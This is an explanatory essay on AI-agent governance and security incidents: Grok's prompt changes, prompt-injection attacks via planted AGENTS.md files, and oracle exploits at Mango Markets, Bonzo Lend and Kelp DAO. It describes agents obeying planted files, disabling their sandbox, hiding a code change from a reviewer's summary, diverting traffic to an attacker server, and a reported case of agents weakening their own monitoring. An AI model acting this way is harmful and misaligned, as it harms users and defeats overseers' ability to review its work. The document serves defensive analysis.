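After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

July was an early test of these measures. The review of prompt edits did not stop the outdated instructions, because they arrived in a code update. xAI has not explained what review that update went through. Anyone who could change the code could in effect change the prompt, so a rule about editing the prompt covered only one way of changing it.

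The monitoring did not work well either. xAI says it first saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8. The update had gone live the previous night and stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. If xAI meant the morning in California, the bot kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed, and they spent some of that time looking for the cause. Pausing the bot before investigating would have stopped the posts sooner, and it seems the right approach for any system that acts in public and can stop without much harm.

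Publication has the best record of the three, partly because outsiders can check it. xAI posted its mid-July adjustments on GitHub. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly releasing the full prompts for several products, including the one for its bot on X and the text it adds for outside developers who use its models. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind and Meta no credit on this point for their most advanced systems.

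However, when the software developer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts, he did not find the line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI had blamed for the July incident. Even someone who had read every published version would have had no warning. Willison concluded that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that the system update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would be a clear improvement if it captured the text the model receives after all the upstream code has run, rather than just the file someone meant to use.

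### How much publishing a rule can do

Publication did bring quick scrutiny of another edit that July. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed the public prompt so that Grok would assume media viewpoints were biased and would "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the change by the morning of July 8. However, the edit was authorised, and the users who complained had no power to block it. Publishing a rule lets outsiders notice a bad change, but someone with authority has to act on it.

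Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, links that published edit to the antisemitic posts, and experts consulted for the article thought Grok's instructions and training had probably contributed. xAI blames the outdated instructions instead. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the published edit had been in place for a day or more before the posts that made headlines. But the edit and the outdated instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, and only xAI could run tests to separate their effects.

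A prompt only partly determines a model's answers. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or adjustments to the model's output. When someone asked for openness about such methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". An outsider who reads a published prompt has to trust that the company is running that text and that nothing else overrides it.

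Some rules should not be public. If the imaginary company published its $500 limit, fraudsters would know to send invoices for $499. It could still get most of the benefit by publishing its rules internally and messaging everyone in the purchasing department whenever somebody edits the supplier list. One of forty colleagues might recognise the name of the clerk's relative. The message would have to be automatic, because a clerk who is adding a relative's firm will not announce it.

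### How coding agents find their instructions

xAI at least controlled the place where Grok's instructions were stored. Coding agents pick up some of theirs from whichever folder they are working in. When such an agent starts, it looks there for a text file with a particular name. AGENTS.md is a format that Codex, Cursor and other products share, and Claude Code has its own version called CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

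Developers use instruction files to tell coding agents how to run a project's tests or which tools to use. A team can write its conventions down once, and every member's agent will follow them. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) explains that the agent loads the file before it begins work, keeps it in effect for the whole session and treats it as trusted. But the file's name and location don't show who wrote it.

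File permissions control who may save a file in a folder. If an agent obeys any file with a certain name in that folder, the same permissions also control who may give it rules, although nobody chose them for that purpose. Suppose the purchasing agents obeyed such files in the folder where the mail system saves suppliers' attachments. Any supplier could then instruct them by giving an attachment the right name, without stealing a password or forging a signature.

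### Three ways to plant a file

The simplest way to plant an instruction file is to put it in a public repository, a project folder that others can download, and wait for someone to start an agent there. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, tested this against Codex in the mode that runs without a person present. Codex silently carried out the planted instructions before starting the user's task. In late October 2026, the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people fell victim, but it does show that attackers consider the method worth some effort.

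An attacker can also plant an instruction file through a dependency, which is other people's code that a project uses. In April 2026, researchers at NVIDIA demonstrated this with a tampered library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. Following the file's instructions, Codex added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of the summary that a human reviewer would read. OpenAI acknowledged the report but judged that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, since a compromised dependency is already dangerous.

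OpenAI is right that such a library could do harm without an agent, because its code already runs on the machine. But the planted file made the harm harder to spot, because the developer's own agent added the delay to the developer's program during ordinary work, and the summary of that work did not mention it.

In the third method, the attacker starts with much less access. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file, written in the simple text format Markdown, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent running in that folder had followed the file's instructions and tried to install a software package that security researchers already knew was malicious. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says it blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

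Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever showed that a web page could have put it there, because a page can start a download by itself and choose the file's name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites tests reported by the news site BleepingComputer, in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file by default and only displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems have long refused to run downloaded programs without the user's approval, but they don't require it for text files because, until recently, a text file could not make a computer do anything.

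OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA does not work here. A malicious web page can normally save a file on the visitor's machine but cannot run commands there. A coding agent that follows the instructions in that file can run them.

### What Forever's tests measured

Forever ran the attacker's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. The 13-kilobyte document reads like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it presents the harmful part as routine tool setup. It led Codex to add an entry to its own settings that launched the attacker's command. The file also instructed Codex to open a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. A company's centrally delivered requirements may rule out such a session, but many machines have no such requirements. A governed agent can also act as an insider threat, with no outside attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that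 agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

The command ran in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Most of those used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and David notes that Forever ran the real package only once. The substitution probably makes little difference to the main result, that Codex nearly always obeyed the file, but it means the tests are weak evidence of how often the real malware would have gone on to do damage.

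VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a file the researchers wrote for Claude Code. It asked Claude to send its traffic through an "internal company gateway" that was actually the researchers' server. When Claude complied, the server received the user's login token and could answer in place of the real model, including with commands for the agent to run. Anthropic withholds saved server addresses to prevent such a diversion, but here the agent changed a project setting itself. The attack succeeded in about half of the tests, and a variant that took effect within the same session succeeded in about a fifth.

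Forever found Claude harder to fool than Codex. The two percentages don't measure that difference, because the tests used different files with different instructions. Both rates are far too high for an agent that comes across such a file by accident.

How often that happens is less certain. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there. Its customers are companies, and one employee doing this once may be enough to count a company in that half, so the share of sessions at risk could be much smaller. The figures are also Forever's own, and KIberblick points out that the report also advertises Forever's product.

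Forever concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. Neither company commented on the research, according to VPNLab, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. That advice is sound, but the companies are still responsible for the design. They could change it so that an agent ignores instruction files in the Downloads folder, or shows the user any new or altered instruction file before following it. Codex already does something similar for users' own hooks.

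Asking for approval at the moment of action is a weaker defence. In *When AI Agents Become the Supply Chain*, Abutbul (2026) describes a demonstration in which a planted AGENTS.md file took effect after the user typed a single character. The approval request showed only a short outer command. The part that read a local file and sent it elsewhere was encoded inside that command, so even a user who read the request carefully before approving it would have been deceived.

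### Who can notice

Users of X noticed all three of Grok's problems because a single prompt governed replies that anyone could read, so thousands of people were in effect testing that prompt at once. Some had a motive to embarrass xAI, which probably helped.

A planted file affects one machine, and the person using that machine may never look at it. Forever's discovery depended on luck, because its software raised an alarm only because the package was already on a list of known malware. The researchers found the instruction file only when they traced the order back. If the attacker had used a new package, the customer might have noticed nothing. The file written by NVIDIA's tampered library is also hard to notice, because it is on the developer's own computer and never in the public copy of the project. JFrog could count its 42 files because they were in repositories that outsiders can search.

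Ordinary security software does not reliably detect planted files. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that a code editor would read when someone opened the project folder. After someone submitted the file on March 19 to VirusTotal, which scans files with many security products, those products failed to detect it for several days. VirusTotal's own analysis tool did flag it, by analyzing what the settings would make the editor do.

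The owner of a machine can instead keep a record of what the files should contain. Workloft runs a coding agent unattended with real credentials, and now scans the agent's instruction and hook files every day. The scanner stores a hash of each known file, then inspects only new or changed files for suspicious content. It caught all ten malicious files that Workloft wrote to test it. On a first run without stored hashes, it wrongly flagged 3 of 116 genuine files.

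The scanner's score of ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people wrote the attacks and the scanner. Workloft concedes that the scanner might miss an attack written in plain language without telltale code. Srivastava's filter for altered wiki pages had the same weakness. Hashes reveal new or changed files whatever their wording, so a cautious owner could have a person review each of those files and skip the content check. But the first set of hashes is taken from whatever is already on the machine, so any file that an attacker planted earlier would be accepted as good.

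### Cleaning up a machine

Deleting a planted file does not undo what the agent did while following it. In Forever's Codex test, the new entry was in a computer-wide settings file, so the attacker's command would run again whenever Codex started, in any folder. The owner has to find and remove such entries by hand. In the Claude Code test, the attacker also had a working login token, which the owner has to replace.

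ClawSec, an open-source tool, detects changes to an agent's instruction files and restores the approved versions. Abutbul points out that a session which has already read a bad file still has its text in the conversation history and may keep acting on it. The owner therefore has to restart every session that was open while the file was present and check what those sessions did. For Grok, by contrast, xAI could correct a single prompt on its own servers, and every later conversation would start from the corrected text.

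## Mango Markets and Bonzo Lend: a manipulated market and a forged price report

In the Grok and AGENTS.md cases, somebody changed or planted the text that an AI system followed. An attacker can also leave a rule unchanged and falsify the facts it depends on. Suppose the purchasing agents may pay up to 10% above the market price for copper wire, which they look up in a feed. Whoever controls that figure can change how much the agents may pay without editing the rule.

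Lending services on blockchains have had this problem for years. Borrowers deposit collateral, which they forfeit if they don't repay the loan, and an oracle supplies the collateral's price. If a service lends 75 cents per dollar of collateral, someone who makes $100 worth of tokens appear to be worth $10,000 can borrow $7,500 and never repay it.

At Mango Markets, the attacker pushed up the real price, and the oracle reported it correctly. At Bonzo Lend, the attacker forged the price report while the real price stayed the same. Several of the usual defences work against only one of these attacks.

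### The trades at Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, with its own token, MNGO. Its users could trade perpetuals, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. When the price rises, the buyer of a perpetual gains what the seller loses. Mango counted these gains as collateral before the trader cashed them in.

On October 11, 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg funded two accounts with about $5 million each. One account sold the other roughly 483 million MNGO perpetuals at 3.8 cents apiece. Because he was on both sides, any gain in one account would be matched by a loss in the other. He then bought large amounts of MNGO itself on the three exchanges the oracle used to set its price. Few people traded the token, so his orders quickly raised the price. US authorities later said it rose roughly thirteenfold within half an hour, to about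 50 cents, and some market data briefly showed 91 cents.

At 50 cents, the buying account had a paper gain of about $223 million (483 million × 46.2 cents). At 91 cents, the gain was about $421 million. The selling account had lost the same amount but held only $5 million, so it could not pay the rest. Eisenberg used the buying account's gain as collateral to borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, nearly everything the service had available. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell back and the collateral was worth very little.

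The oracle had worked properly. The price on the blockchain matched the price outside it (*Ĝ* and *G* in the notation of Werner and colleagues). But a lender needs to know what the collateral would fetch in a sale, and in a thin market the latest trade price is a poor estimate of that. Nobody would have paid 50 cents each for hundreds of millions of MNGO.

On an automated market maker, an exchange that sets its prices by formula, the same purchase raises the price much more in a small pool than in a large one. The usual formula keeps the product of the amounts of the two assets in a pool constant. A pool of 1,000 tokens and $1,000 has a price of $1 per token. A buyer who pays in another $1,000 receives 500 tokens, which leaves 500 tokens and $2,000 in the pool and raises the price to $4. In a pool of a million tokens and $1 million, the same $1,000 would raise the price to about $1.002.

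Eisenberg then proposed a settlement to Mango's DAO. He would return part of the money, the DAO would use its treasury to help cover users' losses, and its members would agree not to seek a criminal investigation. He voted for the proposal with tens of millions of MNGO tokens he had obtained in the attack. It failed, but within days members approved a revised one, under which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million.

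### The case against Eisenberg

The settlement did not bind prosecutors, who charged Eisenberg. In April 2024, after a nine-day trial, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions.

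Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown enough of a connection to New York. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute those charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had deceived Mango. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The platform itself also measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

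The ruling seems narrower than DL News suggests in calling it a rare victory for the theory that "code is law", that people may do whatever a blockchain program lets them do. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged the MNGO trades on other platforms by their effect on the broader market, and did not treat Mango's design as relevant to them. Someone who rigs a price on one exchange therefore can't rely on a program elsewhere having accepted it.

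Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief on December 22, 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that fraud does not require a written contract. They compare Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could change or pause Mango's program, as they did after the attack. Their best argument is probably that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid, because the judge relied on the absence of any such obligation.

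The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. It is also the court that overturned the 2017 wire-fraud conviction of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading, so prosecutors have some reason to worry. (When they filed the brief, Eisenberg was in prison for an unrelated offence.)

Four years after the trades, it is still unsettled whether it is fraud to push up an asset's price and then borrow against it. A company whose agents pay suppliers automatically would be safer writing down what suppliers may not do than assuming a court will infer it from the software.

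### A signature made of zeros

Bonzo Lend is a lending service on the Hedera blockchain. It took some of its prices from Chainlink, the largest oracle network, but it took the price of SAUCE, a small token, only from another network, Supra. Bonzo Lend's program read the latest price in Supra's storage on the blockchain and used it to calculate how much each user could borrow. It did not verify any signatures itself.

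*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a price to reach a blockchain. In a push feed, the oracle's computers write a new price whenever the price has moved far enough or a set time has passed. In a pull feed, the computers only sign prices, and a user who needs one submits it. The pull method is quicker, and users pay only for the updates they want.

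Supra published prices on a schedule but also had a pull contract, which accepted any update with a valid signature from one of Supra's committees, no matter who submitted it. An update by either route replaced the price that Bonzo Lend read, so a stranger could set the price of SAUCE unless the signature check stopped them.

Supra used BLS signatures, which a verifier checks with a function called a pairing. The pairing *e* takes two points on elliptic curves and returns a single value. A multiplier can move from one input to the other without changing the result, so *e*(*x*·*A*, *B*) = *e*(*A*, *x*·*B*).

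The signer picks a secret number *x* and publishes the key *pk* = *x*·*g*, where *g* is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign a message *m*, the signer turns it into a point *H*(*m*) and multiplies that by the secret, which gives the signature *s* = *x*·*H*(*m*). A verifier, who doesn't know *x*, accepts the signature if

*e*(*s*, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *pk*)

For a genuine signature, the left side is *e*(*x*·*H*(*m*), *g*) and the right side is *e*(*H*(*m*), *x*·*g*), which are equal because *x* can move from one argument of *e* to the other. Without *x*, nobody can feasibly find an *s* that satisfies the equation for a genuine key.

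Ordinary multiplication gives the flavour of it. Let *g* = 3 and *x* = 7, so that *pk* = 21. If the message becomes 5, the signature is 35, and the check is 35 × 3 = 5 × 21. Both sides are 105. (Anyone could forge this toy signature by division, which is why real systems use curves.)

If *s* and *pk* are both 0, the check becomes 0 × 3 = 5 × 0, which is true and would still be true if the message became 6 or 600. The points on a curve also include a zero element, and pairing it with any point gives 1. So *e*(0, *g*) = 1 = *e*(*H*(*m*), 0) for every message *m*, including one that reports an absurdly high price for SAUCE.

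An attacker can put any signature in an update, but should not be able to choose the key used to check it. Supra's verifier looked up the key by a committee number that the update supplied. The attacker gave the number 2, for which Supra had not registered a key, and the lookup returned zeros instead of an error. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) reproduces the code, which passes the lookup's result directly to the pairing check. Hedera's built-in pairing function then correctly evaluated the two sides as equal.

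A sound verifier makes three checks, in this order:

1. The committee number belongs to a registered committee, and *pk* is that committee's key.
2. Neither *s* nor *pk* is zero.
3. *e*(*s*, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *pk*).

Supra's verifier made only the third check, and either of the others would have stopped the attack. According to Supra's report, quoted in Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, rejecting zeros "alone would have prevented this attack". Supra has since added both missing checks, along with one that the points lie on the curve.

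Checking that the key is registered generally matters more, however, because rejecting zero excludes only one bad key. If an attacker can get a verifier to use a key they made, they know its secret number and can sign whatever they like.

Cryptographers already knew that zeros were dangerous here. A year before the attack, the security company Zellic (2025) described a related trick. A participant registers several keys that add up to zero, and so passes the test meant to prove that they hold the matching secrets.

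### Forty-four minutes

QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack on July 11, 2026, in Universal Time. At 00:39:53, the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth about $3. Seconds later, they submitted a price update with a normal value, probably to test the route. At 00:51:39, they submitted the forged update, which raised the reported price about a trillionfold. At that price, the deposit was worth around $3 trillion.

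Eight seconds later, the attacker borrowed 6.6 million USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Ten seconds after that, they borrowed 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a form of Hedera's currency. Together the loans were worth about $9.05 million. A second person noticed the false price and borrowed about $1 million more, then contacted Bonzo and promised to return it, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026).

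The false price lasted until 01:36, when Supra's next scheduled update overwrote it. Bonzo paused lending five minutes later. The corrected price did not undo the loans already made, and the attacker moved the money to other blockchains and put it through a service that hides where funds come from. On July 16, the foundation behind Bonzo announced that it and the Hedera Foundation would fund the full restoration of users' positions.

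The flaw had been public for two years. Auditors had examined Bonzo's own contracts, but Bonzo's bug bounty programme excluded third-party contracts, including Supra's verifier. Rekt found no outside review of the verifier Bonzo relied on. The only named audit it found of Supra's oracle work covered code for a different blockchain.

Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, suspects that the attacker used AI to find the flaw, because an AI system can read every line and every edge case without tiring. This guess is plausible, since anyone could read the code and the error takes only a few lines to explain.

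A company that governs agents may have a similar gap if it buys an enforcement point from one supplier and a policy server from another, because each supplier may test its own product while nobody tests the signature check between them. The company can test the check itself by sending the enforcement point four bad policy files: one with no signature, one with a signature of zeros, one that names an unknown key, and one with a valid signature from a key the company never registered. The enforcement point should reject all four. The unsigned file is a realistic test because Open Policy Agent accepts one if nobody has configured verification.

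### Several sources and the middle price

Werner and colleagues distinguish attacks on these services that are nearly instantaneous and cost the attacker nothing if they fail from those that take time and can lose the attacker money. Eisenberg's attack was the second kind. He had to spend real money on MNGO, and other traders could have sold him theirs at the inflated price until his money ran out. The Bonzo attacker risked a few dollars. Defences that make an attack more expensive therefore help much more against a manipulated market than against a forged report.

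Many oracles collect prices from several exchanges and report the median, the middle value. If five exchanges quote 4, 4, 4, 50 and 50 cents, the median is 4, so an attacker has to move at least three of them. Mango's oracle used only three exchanges, and Eisenberg bought on all of them. More exchanges would have raised his costs, but perhaps by less than expected, because when a price rises on one exchange, other traders buy the token where it is still cheap and sell it where it is expensive. Their trades raise the price on exchanges that the attacker never touched.

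A median does not prevent forgery if the oracle calculates it before signing, because a forger can skip that step and write in a finished price. It helps if the lending service itself takes the median of separate oracles. With three oracles reporting 0.2, 0.2 and a trillion, Bonzo Lend would have used 0.2. Two oracles would also have been enough if the program had stopped lending whenever they differed by more than, say, 5%. Comparing oracles would not have protected Mango, because honest oracles would all have reported the inflated price.

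### Averages over time

A time-weighted average weights each price by how long it lasted. Suppose an attacker has a position like Eisenberg's, 480 million perpetuals bought at 4 cents, and keeps the price at 50 cents for ten minutes.

- If the service uses the latest price, the paper gain is about $221 million.
- If it uses the average over an hour, the price is (50 × 4 + 10 × 50) / 60, or about 11.7 cents, and the gain is about $37 million.
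- If it uses the average over a day, the price is about 4.3 cents and the gain is about $1.5 million.

With the daily average, the attack would probably cost more than it earned. The attacker would have to keep the price up for many hours while everyone who owned MNGO tried to sell.

Averaging prices over time would not have protected Bonzo Lend, because a forger can make the false price as large as they like. A price of a trillion HBAR, counted for only the eight seconds before the first loan, would have raised a full day's average to about 93 million HBAR per token, and 250 SAUCE would still have been valued at well over a billion dollars. A median of the day's readings would have worked better, because it does not depend on how extreme one of them is.

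### Limits on each change

A limit on how far the price can move in one update would have blocked the forged price. QuillAudits recommends applying such a check whether or not the signature is valid. But if the limit is 10% per update and a forger can send unlimited updates, 157 of them, which a program could send in minutes, would raise the reported value of $3 of collateral to more than $9 million. A limit of 10% per hour would stretch that rise over six and a half days, during which genuine updates would keep bringing the price back down. An hourly limit would also have helped at Mango, where the thirteenfold rise would have taken 27 hours.

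But real prices sometimes move quickly, and then the limit itself makes the reported price false. Suppose a token crashes from $100 to $50 within an hour, and the limit holds the reported price at $90. A service that lends 75% of the collateral's value will then lend $67.50 against a token that anyone can buy for $50. People will buy the token, borrow against it and keep the difference.

Long averages have the same weakness, and attackers look for outdated prices. According to BlockSec, someone took about $6 million in July 2026 from the investment service Summer.fi, which still counted certain tokens at nearly full value months after most of the assets behind them had become unrecoverable.

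So it seems better to treat a sudden price jump as a reason to stop lending than to smooth it out. A circuit breaker suspends new loans until the price settles or a person has checked it. Honest users have to wait, and someone who can trigger the breaker at will can halt the service, as is usually true of systems that fail closed. For Bonzo Lend, though, the breaker would have meant 44 minutes without new loans.

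In a simulation by Xiong and colleagues, a combination of smoothing, a circuit breaker and other protections reduced the price error from an attack from 55.56% to less than 5%. That is encouraging for attacks of moderate size, but the error was about 1,200% at Mango and far larger at Bonzo Lend, so the result is little evidence of how the combination would have performed there.

A cap on the total that users can borrow against one token limits the damage from both kinds of attack, because it works even when the price is wrong. If Bonzo Lend had capped loans against SAUCE at $100,000, the attacker could have borrowed no more than that, however high the forged price.

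But the cap has to cover every way of adding collateral. Venus, a lending service on BNB Chain, had capped deposits of the thinly traded token THE at 14.5 million. In March 2026, an attacker bypassed the cap by "donating" tokens instead of depositing them, and ended up with 53.2 million as collateral. Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* puts the loans at about $14.9 million and the final loss at just over $2 million.

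### More cases from 2026

Three more attacks in 2026 had the same causes. In one, at the lending service Nostra, a rigged trading pool became one of the feed's inputs, so the oracle passed on a price the attacker had set, much as at Mango. In another, at the trading and lending platform Hydration, the attacker used a forged update, as at Bonzo Lend.

The attack on Ostium, a trading platform, is harder to classify because the attackers compromised the infrastructure behind its prices. Anyone who reaches the systems that sign prices can put valid signatures on false prices. Better signature checks can't catch these, so the service has to rely on a second price source, a circuit breaker or a cap.

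Attackers can also show false data to a genuine verifier, as they did at Kelp DAO, or replace a service's oracle if they have administrative control of the service.

### Signed rules built on unsigned facts

Companies sometimes generate rules automatically from outside data. Suppose the company with 200 purchasing agents stops maintaining its supplier list by hand. Instead, a program reads a public review site every night, adds any firm with an average rating of at least 4.5 stars from 20 or more reviews, and signs the new list. A fraudster sets up a firm and writes 20 glowing reviews for it. The program adds the firm that night, and all 200 agents are then allowed to pay it.

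As with the clerk's edit, the enforcement points will correctly accept the signature on the new list. But the signature doesn't verify the quality of the reviews, so in practice anyone who can post a review can add a supplier.

Mango had this problem, and stricter signature checks would not solve it. The fraudster could also copy the Bonzo Lend attack and forge the review site's answer to the nightly program. To prevent that, the program has to verify where the data came from. A company that reads outside data needs defences against both attacks, and may easily buy one defence thinking it stops both.

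The facts behind a rule, unlike copies of the rule, can come from independent sources, so the methods that oracles use become useful again. The company could require good reviews on three sites, which would make the fraud more expensive but not impossible. It could count only reviews more than 90 days old, giving the sites time to remove fakes. It could have a person approve the list whenever more than two new names appear in one night.

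The best source would probably be one that is expensive to fake, such as a record of goods the company has already received from the supplier. A review costs almost nothing to write, whereas inflating the price of MNGO took millions of dollars.

The company also needs a cap on what all its agents can pay in total. With only a $500 limit per payment, 200 agents could pay a fraudster $100,000 in one morning. If the whole company could pay a new supplier at most $2,000 in its first month, the fake reviews would earn the fraudster no more than that. The agents would then have to share a running total, which the company would also need to protect. For copper wire, the company could add a fixed maximum price per kilogram, so that a false market price couldn't make the agents pay more than that.

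Rollback is harder when a program writes the rules. If the head of purchasing notices the fraudulent firm and restores yesterday's list, the program will read the same reviews that night and add the firm again. At Bonzo Lend, the next scheduled update repaired the price because Supra's own data was still good. Here the update would restore the bad rule, so the company has to block the firm by name or pause the program until it has dealt with the reviews. It should also keep a copy of the data behind each version of the list, because otherwise nobody can tell which other suppliers got in the same way.

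## Kelp DAO: a verifier that was shown false data

In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO using a genuine signature, unlike the Bonzo Lend attacker, who got a program to accept a signature that no key had made. The Kelp DAO thieves corrupted the servers that supplied the signer's data and left the signing key alone.

### What the bridge had to know

Kelp DAO takes deposits of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns a return by staking them, which means pledging them to help run the network. Depositors receive a token called rsETH, which they can redeem, sell or borrow against.

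Some holders want to use rsETH on other blockchains, but a token cannot leave the blockchain that records it. Kelp therefore ran a bridge. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) explains how it worked. (Aave is the lending service where most of the stolen tokens ended up.) A holder locks rsETH in a contract on Ethereum, and the bridge issues the same number of IOUs on the other blockchain. To go back, the holder destroys the IOUs and the contract releases the locked tokens. The IOUs are fully backed as long as

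rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ IOUs on all other blockchains

The contract on Ethereum cannot check whether anyone has destroyed IOUs on another blockchain, just as it cannot look up a price, so it relies on messages. Kelp's messages travelled over a system from the company LayerZero, in which each application relies on one or more verifiers. A verifier reads the blockchain that a message supposedly came from and signs the message if it is recorded there. Kelp's bridge required a signature from one verifier, which LayerZero itself ran.

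The verifier read each blockchain through RPC nodes, which are servers that return blockchain data on request. The security of the $292 million therefore depended on data from a few servers that Kelp did not run.

### Six weeks of preparation

The breach began on March 6, according to LayerZero's account. The attackers tricked one of its developers and stole the session keys that kept the developer logged in. They used the keys to enter the cloud environment where LayerZero ran its own nodes, and altered two nodes that the verifier used. Security companies that investigated attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

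LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) explains that the altered nodes sent false data only to the verifier. They sent correct data to every other internet address, including those used by the company's own monitoring, so staff who checked the nodes would have found nothing wrong.

The verifier also used an outside provider's nodes, which the attackers had not corrupted. On April 18, from 10:20 to 11:40 a.m. Pacific time, the attackers flooded these nodes with so much traffic that the verifier could not get answers and switched to the two corrupted nodes.

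At 10:35, Ethereum accepted message number 308, which appeared to come from a blockchain called Unichain, and the contract released 116,500 of its 116,723 rsETH. Nobody had destroyed any IOUs on Unichain, where the counter of outgoing messages still stood at 307. The verifier also signed a message 309, for another 40,000 rsETH, but by then Kelp had frozen the receiving address and the transfer failed.

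Stricter protection of the signing key would have changed nothing, because a signer with bad information will still produce a valid signature.

### Switching to a corrupted backup

The backup servers, meant to keep the service running when others failed, gave the attackers a way in. How much an attacker can achieve by flooding servers with traffic depends on how the verifier combines their answers. A simplified verifier might have two nodes of its own and one outside node. If it accepts whatever the reachable nodes agree on, an attacker can deceive it by corrupting its own two nodes and flooding the outside one so that it can't respond. Requiring any two of the three to agree doesn't help, because the two corrupted nodes already form a majority. But if the verifier requires the outside node to agree with at least one of its own, flooding the outside node only stops the bridge.

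LayerZero (2026) has since let verifiers set such requirements separately for internal and outside nodes. The drawback is that anyone who can flood the outside provider can halt transfers. Transfers on this bridge would have waited about 80 minutes.

A company with a backup policy server faces the same choice. If its 200 purchasing agents switch to the backup whenever the main server stops responding, an intruder who controls only the backup can make them obey it by knocking the main server offline. The company could let agents accept restrictions from the backup, such as the removal of a supplier, but wait for the main server to return before accepting new suppliers or higher limits. It should also treat every unplanned switch as a possible attack.

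### Would a second verifier have helped?

LayerZero maintains that several independent verifiers would have stopped the attack. This is almost certainly right if a second verifier had used its own nodes, because it would have found no message 308 on Unichain and refused to sign.

If both verifiers had read from the same two corrupted nodes, the second might still have saved the money, because the nodes sent false data only to the first verifier's address. But the attackers controlled the nodes and could have sent false data to the second verifier too, so it would have helped only if they had overlooked it.

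Another company is unlikely to use LayerZero's internal nodes. It is more likely to share an outside provider, and LayerZero's new options include a category for shared outside nodes. If attackers flood a shared provider, both verifiers may fall back on their own nodes, and the attackers still have to corrupt each verifier's nodes. If they corrupt the provider, both verifiers may sign based on false data. Shared software is also a risk, which is presumably why LayerZero is writing a second version of its verifier program in another language.

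Suppose, for illustration, that each of two verifiers has a 1% chance per year of signing a false message. If the causes are entirely separate, the chance that both sign the same one is at most 0.01%. If half of each verifier's risk comes from a provider they share, the chance is about 0.5%, or fifty times higher.

The number of verifiers is a poor measure of a bridge's safety until someone has checked what they have in common. LayerZero described its two corrupted nodes as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection, but the attackers got into both.

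### Who chose a single verifier?

In its first statement, LayerZero blamed Kelp for using a single verifier despite advice to use several, and said its protocol had worked as intended. Kelp replied in May that this setup was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had approved it in private messages, according to yyctrader in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. Kelp also announced that it would move its bridge to Chainlink.

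LayerZero denied this. In a statement quoted by cryptonewz (2026), it said that the defaults on almost all routes used several verifiers, and that where a template showed only one, that verifier was a dummy that rejected every message until the developer made a proper choice. LayerZero wrote in its full report of May 18 that Kelp began with two required verifiers and reduced them to one, according to the news site The Defiant.

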